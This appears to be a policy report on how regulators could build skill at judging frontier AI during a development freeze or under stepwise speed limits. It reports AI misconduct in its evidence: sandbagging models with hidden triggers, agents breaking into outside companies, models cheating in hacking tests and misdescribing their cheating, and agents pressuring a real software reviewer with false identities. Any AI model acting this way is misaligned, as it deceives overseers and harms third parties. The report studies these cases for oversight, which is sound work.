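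In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested human auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means that a model hides its ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed badly unless the input contained a secret trigger, which for one was an unusual indentation in a list of tools. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages halfway through, to attract suspicion.

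A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models further. It judged one of the five models correctly, and the only model it declared fit for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train. If a model's score jumped after it had seen a single correct answer, it had probably been sandbagging. This time the team judged two of the five correctly.

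The blue team ran out of time before it could try the training method on every model and task. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model. That supports the view that the shortage is of study time, though the people who did the later analysis already knew the answers. The game was also deliberately hard, because the red team trained its models to fool auditors. The game matters for a freeze because the auditors had plenty to learn from its models, even though all of them were open and well behind the frontier.

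### Incidents and supervised trials

People who used existing models during a freeze would run into failures that no tester had thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then used the incident to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These figures come from a launch announcement, and the zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

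A public agency could work the same way. Its analysts would reconstruct the task the system was doing when it failed, recreate the conditions of the failure in a closed environment, and run several released models through them many times. They could find what caused the failure by changing one condition at a time. They would need the company's logs to do this well.

Some regulators already learn from models in use. In September 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a review of how firms use and prepare for frontier models with hacking abilities. The Bank of England published a companion article on harnesses the same day. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms said the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and data around it. Officials could keep collecting this kind of knowledge throughout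 a freeze.

A regulatory sandbox goes further by letting firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. The FCA's version for AI is called AI Live Testing. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, to test uses such as payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. A specialist company, Advai, provides technical support. Testing runs until the end of the year, and an evaluation report is due in early 2027. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice, already draws on these trials.

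Trials like these give officials good practice in watching a firm make decisions about a product with real customers. But banks volunteer for the scheme and mostly apply models that other companies trained. An official could supervise all eight firms without ever seeing how a frontier developer decides whether its next model is safe.

Regulators can also simulate effects that have not yet appeared. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported in April 2026 that the Bank of England planned to test whether AI agents in financial markets might copy one another and deepen a sell-off. The bank was responding to members of parliament who had accused it of waiting to see what happened. A simulation is weaker evidence than an observed event because its results depend on assumptions about how the agents behave, but the bank gets that evidence before any damage occurs.

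### A two-year programme for 100 people

A hypothetical agency starts a two-year freeze with 100 staff: 40 testers in ten teams of four, 10 people who build the exercises, 15 incident analysts, 20 lawyers and case officers, and 15 managers and engineers. These numbers are invented, but the time for each audit comes from the sandbagging game.

Every quarter, each team of testers receives five models and 240 person-hours. Some models have a planted flaw, and others only behave oddly. In some rounds no model has a flaw, so teams cannot assume there is one to find. For each model, the team estimates the probability of a flaw and records its evidence. The builders then reveal the answers, and the teams review their mistakes.

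Eight rounds would take 19,200 hours, or about 15 percent of the testers' time if each works 1,600 hours a year. They would produce 400 verdicts, 200 in each year. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one team, which was too little to estimate how often auditors succeed. With 200 verdicts a year, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a rise from 40 to 60 percent between the first year and the second would be hard to attribute to chance. For a single team, with 20 verdicts a year, the margin is about 22 points. Both margins are understated, because teams that examine the same models tend to make the same mistakes.

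Every two months, three panels of testers, lawyers and case officers make a mock licensing decision on a model that a company has already released. They see only the documents that existed on the release date and have ten working days to say yes, no or yes with conditions. They also forecast particular events whose outcomes the people who built the exercise already know, such as whether outsiders would get past the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons within three months.

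They can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the safeguards failed, a panel that had put the chance of failure at 20 percent scores 0.64, and one that had put it at 70 percent scores 0.09. A panel that always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

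The builders would tamper with some of the files. One file might contain results from testing software that counts failures as successes. The panel could use a weighted marking scheme for the company's safety policy, like the one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gave one developer 25 percent for its account of how post-training enhancements affect its tests. Some of the lawyers would play the company and withhold a document, and the case officers would have to draft a request that obtains it. Staff may remember what happened to a famous model, so the builders should choose obscure ones and remove the names.

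Elicitation contests, repeated red-teaming and incident studies would fill most of the remaining time. Inspectors would also spend some weeks at companies that are still improving and selling existing models. In the last audit round, outsiders would plant the flaws using methods the agency had never seen, as a first check on whether its skill at finding them carries over to anything new.

| Exercise | How staff find out whether they were right | Model behaviour | Developers' work | Judging evidence and deciding | Legal powers |
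|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation contest | The best score any team reaches | Much | Little | Some | None |
| Repeated red-teaming | Other testers reproduce the failure; the company repairs it | Much | Little | Some | None |
| Blind audit | The builders reveal the planted flaws | Much | Little | Much | None |
| Mock licensing decision | The record of what happened after release | Little | Some | Much | Some |
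| Incident study | The reconstruction produces the same failure | Much | Some, with the company's logs | Some | Some, if officials must demand the logs |
| Supervised trial or stay inside a company | Results in use; often no clear answer | Some | Much | Some | Little |

The programme is strongest on model behaviour and on judging evidence, and weakest on legal powers.

### Limits and replies

Somebody already knows the answer to every exercise, and auditors may just learn the habits of the people who set the exercises. The results from Sheshadri and colleagues make this a serious worry. Their best tool found the hidden behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs when the model had learned it from documents. The tool lost most of its advantage over ordinary chat when the model had learned the behaviour from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An agency that practised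 only on the first kind of model would greatly overestimate its skill. It can vary the methods and bring in outsiders, as in the last round of the programme, but the exercises can only include flaws that somebody has thought of.

Mock decisions also lack the stakes of real ones, but supporters of a freeze can answer that some real decisions would remain. If Karnofsky was right that a post-training enhancement could make an existing model dangerous, a ruling on such an enhancement could matter a great deal. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, argue that the act should at first serve as a framework for learning, because nobody yet knows how to apply many of its requirements. National authorities can obtain even the code of AI systems used in high-risk settings, and can withdraw those systems from the market. None of this requires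 a new frontier model, although a dispute over recruitment software is very different from a decision about a system that might help someone build a weapon.

Developers may lose interest in helping regulators during a freeze. A company that is about to launch a model has reasons to let a public institute test it, including good publicity and early warning of problems. With no launch ahead, it gains little from giving staff time to a regulator's training exercise. This could be a problem in the US, where the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Legal powers would help, and the terms of the freeze might too. If developers could resume training models only once the regulator was competent, they would want it to learn quickly, though they would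 also want it to declare itself ready too soon.

Without access to weights or training records, officials would learn less. The agent in AuditBench reached 35.5 percent with chat alone, and the tool that reached 58.0 percent has to bypass the chat format, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do. In the sandbagging game, the blue team caught its most deceptive model only once it was able to train the model. The team had also spent more hours by then, so the improvement may not be due to access alone. Open models solve part of the problem because anyone can examine and retrain them, but they don't come with the developer's internal records. That matters because in AuditBench, how a flaw got into a model largely determined which tools could find it.

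Critics can also point out that an agency does not need a freeze for most of this. The models with planted flaws are already public, and the audits would take only 15 percent of the testers' time. But testers with a launch deadline tend to postpone anything that can wait, and a freeze would remove those deadlines for everyone at once. A government could get some of the same benefit by hiring a second group of testers who never work on launches, though they would not get to work with the newest models.

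## The case for advancing in small steps instead of freezing

Supporters of advancing in small steps want regulators to have more time to study new systems than live development allows, without cutting off the supply of new systems as a freeze would. Developers would make their models somewhat stronger, stop while outsiders study the result, and continue only if the study raises no serious concerns. Karnofsky described a sequence of small scale-ups and stops in 2023, and by November 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking Congress to require something similar.

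If AI development advanced in small steps, an agency would get repeated practice. It would examine each new model, decide whether the developer may continue, and see what happened before examining the next one. But the public would bear the risk of every step.

### Pauses with a trigger

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted a conditional pause instead of a ban on everything above GPT-4. Developers would continue until a model reached a set level of danger in standard evaluations, then stop until they could show that they had dealt with the danger. For example, they might have to stop once a model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running without help.

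A conditional pause comes later than an immediate one, so researchers have stronger models to study when it begins. Officials would also have seen those models in public use, which helps most with misuse because it is hard to predict what people will try. But the rule is more complicated, developers might game the tests, and the trigger might not go off in time. Supporters thought they could make that last risk tiny by setting the threshold low.

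Whether a trigger causes a pause depends on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. Heavy elicitation nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on one set of programming problems, so a trigger set between the two scores would have stopped its developer only if the testers had tried hard. An agency therefore needs considerable skill before the first pause and can't count on the pause to provide it.

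*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends the idea to a whole industry. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told about the failure and pause related work. They analyse the dangerous ability, add precautions and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper considers a voluntary version, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests models from several companies, and a legal requirement. The single auditor would probably learn the most, because it could compare failures across companies. Antitrust law is an obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

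Under any of these versions, officials get time to study only after a model fails. If every model passes, whether because it is safe or because the tests are poor, development never stops.

### Carlsmith on stopping and starting again

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes here in his own name, pays more attention to how development resumes. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he calls stopping dangerous work "red-lighting" and approving the next stage "green-lighting". He thinks a plan for restraint should usually include both and leave room for safety research and harmless uses of AI. He warns against picturing a single pause, after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards developers have a reasonable chance of meeting.

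Carlsmith imagines companies within one country competing much as they do now. Before a potentially dangerous next stage, a company would submit a safety case to a government body that does not build AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. The body's staff would need to see several companies' confidential methods, keep them from competitors, and rule on them. Of all the proposed arrangements, this one would probably teach officials the most about judging evidence, because developers would have to wait for their ruling.

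Carlsmith supports quite a lot of delay. He thinks a perfectly coordinated world would probably hold back superintelligence for several years. He roughly estimates that each further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. But he objects to standards close to formal proof, because people would keep dying of other causes in the meantime and other threats to civilisation would remain.

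He also doubts that a total stop could last for decades. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a halted leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He acknowledges that progress might slow during a pause, but he expects research on methods to be much harder to police than large data centres.

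Approving each step of development is harder across borders. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, it would have to assume that its methods would leak. Inspectors can check a halt partly by finding and counting chips, without learning how anyone's models work, but they can't approve a next step that way. Unless someone solves this problem, the expertise needed to approve steps would build up mostly inside national agencies.

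### Outsiders inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress but not a halt to training. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is close to the view that existing models are enough to learn from, though Amodei takes it as a reason to slow down rather than stop.

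The first step of the Anthropic co-founder's plan is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

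Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems by mid-October. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

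Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, asks how the evaluators would be chosen. She argues that companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

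Ramos's objection matters for learning as well as for independence. Bank examiners work for a public authority, which retains what they learn when they move to another bank. METR is a private nonprofit, so most of the tacit knowledge its six embedded evaluators gain at Anthropic will stay with them. It may not even reach their colleagues, since Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A government could acquire this knowledge by placing its own staff on the team or by hiring evaluators when they leave.

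A team of six is also very small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

Ramos would use a slowdown to build public expertise, and would prefer that governments call for the slowdown. She mentions a US executive order that calls on frontier companies to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. She argues that assessing a frontier model in that time would take "massive public sector expertise", which governments would first have to invest in.

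Amodei's later proposals give the state a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for legislation that includes testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he suggested giving the government authority to block unsafe models and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

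The waiting period comes closest to pausing for study after each step. Even while it lasts, it restricts less than a freeze, because engineers could keep developing the next model with older tools. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects from the other side that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

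In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators also often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first and called for binding tests once the risks were clearer. On this view, the law should also advance in steps, with each set of rules producing evidence for the next.

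### An economic model of speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for limiting the pace of a risky technology. In its model, a company chooses the technology's level in each period, meaning how far it has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it. The technology is either good or dangerous, and nobody knows for certain which. A higher level increases society's gains from a good technology and its losses from a dangerous one. The company can raise the level or hold it steady, but never lower it.

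Advancing the technology and waiting both provide information about the danger, and the two can interact. Some side effects might appear only after the technology has reached a high level and enough time has passed, and a new result can change how an earlier one should be interpreted. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures a large share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

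A regulator in this model could tax the company, set a fixed cap or use some more complicated rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator first works out how it would raise the level if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In simplified notation, it chooses levels L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ L_T to maximise

E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, Lₜ) ],

where V is society's expected payoff in period t, μₜ is the current probability that the technology is good, and β is a discount factor that makes later payoffs count for less. The levels must never fall, because the technology is irreversible. Each Lₜ then becomes the company's cap for that period. The company may go anywhere up to the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it. The cap is adaptive because each choice depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so good news can raise it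 and bad news can hold it where it is.

Under Theorem 1, no other rule guarantees society more than this cap does in the worst case, across everything the company might privately learn and all the risk-loving preferences it is allowed to have. The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than follow its own best path. If the company knows more, it may choose to stop below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, because the company likes risk more than society does, society does at least as well on average when the company holds back as it would have done on the regulator's path.

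Theorem 2 shows that if there is a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps the worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. A company that expected the regulator to replace its rule could stall or rush ahead to influence the next one.

Neither theorem rules out a freeze. If the regulator's own best path is to hold the level steady for two years, the adaptive speed limit is a two-year freeze. The theorems support a cap that responds to evidence rather than a fixed schedule, but they don't determine how high the cap should be. They also rest on strong assumptions: the regulator can observe the level and enforce the cap, the company has no rivals, and it never profits from a technology that harms society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor them.

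They suggest that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. This is their interpretation of history, not a result of the model, and they wrote it in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Two earlier economic models each focus on one kind of learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), society learns about the risks as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. A freeze in such a model delays the benefits but loses no information. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans studied learning that comes from use, which generally favours faster adoption because harms come to light sooner. If use is the only source of information, society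 learns nothing during a freeze.

People on either side of the argument about a freeze could therefore pick a model that suits them, and that choice would largely determine their conclusion. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid having to choose between such models, but they don't estimate how much people learn from waiting and how much from doing, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Their model is also about learning whether a technology is dangerous, not about officials getting better at their jobs. It assumes that the regulator's information depends only on the current level and date, not on the steps taken to get there. In their model, an agency that first saw a much stronger AI model after a two-year freeze would know as much as one that had examined several AI models in between. Anyone who thinks officials learn through practice would reject that assumption.

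Koh and Sanguanmoo come closer in one extension, where a dangerous technology can become safe over time as researchers find remedies or governments build institutions. They assume that this happens no faster at higher levels. This gives a second reason to wait, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But better institutions in this extension make the technology less dangerous without making the regulator's judgements more accurate.

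### A worked example

A small example, with invented numbers and not taken from Koh and Sanguanmoo, shows when a step can be better than a freeze. A technology has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. Full use for one period is worth +1 if the technology is safe and −4 if it is dangerous, and the value of partial use is proportional. There are two periods, and value in the second counts for 0.9 as much. Without more information, full use is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per period, so a regulator would not allow it.

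Suppose the regulator freezes the technology for the first period and gets a signal that is right 60 percent of the time. The probability that the technology is safe and the signal is reassuring is 0.42, and the probability that it is dangerous and the signal is still reassuring is 0.12. Full use after a reassuring signal therefore adds 0.42 × 1 − 0.12 × 4 = −0.06 to the expected payoff. The regulator would do better to keep the technology out of use whatever the signal, so the freeze is worth 0.

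Now suppose the regulator immediately allows 10 percent of full use and cannot reverse it. The expected loss in the first period is 0.05. In return, the regulator gets a signal that is right 80 percent of the time. After a reassuring signal, full use contributes 0.56 × 1 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.32. After an alarming one, use stays at 10 percent and contributes a tenth of (0.14 × 1 − 0.24 × 4), or −0.082. The total is −0.05 + 0.9 × (0.32 − 0.082), or about 0.16.

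| Policy | First period | Second period, after a reassuring signal | Second period, after an alarming signal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, signal 60% accurate | 0 | 0 (no use) | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversible 10% step, signal 80% accurate | −0.05 | 0.32 | −0.082 | 0.16 |
| Freeze, signal 80% accurate | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.29 |

The second-period figures are already weighted by the probability of each signal, but not discounted. A freeze has some value once its signal is more than about 63 percent accurate, and it does better than the step above about 73 percent. If the step were reversible, it would be worth about 0.24, and the freeze would need a signal about 77 percent accurate to beat it.

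These thresholds don't describe real AI, but they show that the step is worth taking only if it provides clearly better information than a freeze. The example could account for staff skill by making the signals more accurate. Two years of practice on existing models might raise the accuracy of what an agency learns during a freeze from 60 to 75 percent, which would make the freeze the better choice. The same practice might also help the agency interpret the results of a step, so its effect on the comparison is uncertain.

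### Steps that are too large

With an 80 percent accurate signal, the step in the example is worth taking only if it is smaller than about 23 percent of full use. A larger step lets a dangerous technology do more harm before the regulator knows about it, and more of that harm continues afterwards. Even a 10 percent step is safe enough only because harm grows in proportion to use. If a dangerous system did its full damage at 10 percent, the step would be worth about −1.6 at best.

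Harm from AI may well be disproportionate in this way. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an evaluation, before any public release. Training and testing a model that can break out of its test environment may already be a large step, even if few people ever use it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

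Developers also can't control the size of a step very precisely. Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in hacking skill. A developer that intended a small improvement might get a large one, and nobody would know until they had tested the model.

Amodei answers that developers can make the risks very small if they take enough care. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", and that a company that races to the front to set an example makes others race too. If he is right about the standards, an agency could follow a series of careful approvals and learn mainly that the early steps were survivable.

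### Steps that nobody can measure

To limit the pace of AI progress, a regulator has to be able to measure it. Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that the same amount of compute produces roughly twice as much effective progress every eight months. A regulator that allowed the same increase in compute each year would therefore approve larger and larger steps in capability. It could tighten the limit over time, but it would have to estimate how fast methods were improving.

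Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they vary with the harness. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were so far apart that no one could apply a rule limiting each step to 20 points without first agreeing on a harness. A model might also deliberately score below its ability.

Carlsmith thinks a single scale of "AI capability" can mislead people, since a narrow tool and an independent agent may be equally impressive but pose very different dangers. Fist and Khan would set thresholds for particular activities in automated AI research, where AI systems do the work of improving AI. These thresholds would be more precise than a single scale and would give officials something definite to look for inside a company. Fist and Khan acknowledge that it's still unclear which activities should count. An agency would have to work that out before it could regulate the steps, and it could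 do much of this during a freeze.

### Steps that come too quickly

The pause after each step is useful only if it lasts long enough for officials to finish their study. ENISA's negotiations over Mythos would have used up a 14-day pause, and possibly a 90-day one. Any such scheme would need to settle officials' access before the pause begins.

Even with access, two weeks is short, because a team of four would have only about 320 working hours. The auditors in the sandbagging game had somewhat less time and misjudged most of their models, even though those models were much weaker. Sixty days would give a team of four about 1,400 hours. That might be enough to test one model properly, but lawyers and case officers would need part of the period to reach a decision, and several companies might submit models at once.

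In the worked example, rushing makes an agency's signal less accurate. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the value of the step falls from 0.16 to about 0.01, and below about 69 percent the step does more harm than good. Fist and Khan can't rule out jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day if AI systems take over most AI research. No agency could study each jump separately at that pace.

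Longer stops leave more time for study but produce fewer decisions to learn from. With a wait of 60 to 90 days after each model, one developer could take at most four to six steps a year, and probably fewer counting training time. Those decisions would be realistic, but four to six cases are too few to show whether an agency's judgement is improving. The agency would still need audits of models with planted flaws to find that out.

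Each stop could last until the agency's staff have finished with the last step, instead of for a fixed period. Amodei's proposal partly allows this, because an agency could extend the wait. A capable agency would then set the pace of development. If an agency could not keep up, the stops would grow longer until they amounted to a freeze, and its staff would have to develop the skills they lacked by working with the models they already had.

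## What public AI evaluators have learned from new models and from old ones

Public evaluators have published enough since 2025 to roughly check the first two positions. If officials learn mainly from live development, most of their findings should depend on new models. If existing models are enough, many findings should come from systems that people could already use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest record. Its American counterpart focused on Chinese models in the evaluations discussed here, which it published under its earlier name, CAISI.

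Staff can use older models to learn how to test for an attack, but they may need a new model to discover that the attack has become possible.

### An attack that earlier models could not finish

AISI's hacking tests are the best evidence that evaluators learn from new models. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt ends once the agent has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

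Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

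Someone who had studied only earlier models would probably have underestimated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. AISI tracks the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that the best models can complete with at least 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether the two models marked a faster trend or an isolated jump, and it had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

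In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new release. Officials might therefore still see some jumps under a cap that allowed post-training enhancements.

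AISI staff developed the skills needed for these tests earlier, with weaker models. Before publishing the Mythos result, they had built both networks and run seven models through them. In doing so, they designed a long attack, decided what counted as a step and learned how the token limit affects the score. They learned from Mythos Preview that they now needed harder networks, with active defenders. They could have built those sooner, but they had little reason to until a model finished the easy version.

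### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a public agency can run these models on its own machines without asking for access. The models would remain available during a freeze, and developers might keep releasing new ones.

In July 2026, AISI published its first public study of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones at hacking. Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task, and also ran the models through The Last Ones and other simulated networks. The study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched leading models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model that was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had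 measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The testers made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

CAISI (2026) evaluated one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

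pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the results, then puts ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times as high. If GPT-5.5 solved a task 80 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 would be expected to solve it less than a quarter of the time.

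DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two assessments differed largely because CAISI ran tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software benchmark that CAISI had built. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup worked. CAISI gained useful experience in judging a developer's claims, and it needed neither a frontier model nor the developer's help to do so.

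Britain's AISI and America's CAISI reached somewhat different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind other models. AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months earlier, but weaker on The Last Ones than one released seven months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months across five subjects. The two teams would not need to wait for another model to study how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks.

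Evaluators can also learn from the safeguards of weaker models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

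If developers had agreed in late 2025 to train nothing stronger than the best existing models, DeepSeek could still have made V4, which was only about as capable as GPT-5. Officials would continue to receive unfamiliar models during such a freeze for as long as other developers were catching up with the frontier. They could practise testing models they had never seen, although few of the models' abilities would be new to them.

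Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a less clear case. The two institutes tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so they called their results preliminary. K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6, so a freeze that began in January would probably have ruled it out.

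### Models that break the rules of a test

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it examined sometimes cheated in hacking tests. Each test has a hidden string for the model to find and rules about how to find it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules ranged from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Some looked for answers online, and others attacked systems that were not part of the test. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another model to detect the cheating, and that model may have missed some.

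Testers could probably have learned most of this from older models. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thought that training methods had a large influence. It also found that asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's testing systems through an outside service and triggered a security alert.

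A week after this report, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving another hacking test. The institute had been comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm.

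Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Even so, the pattern suggests that AISI would probably not have seen this behaviour if it had tested only the other five models.

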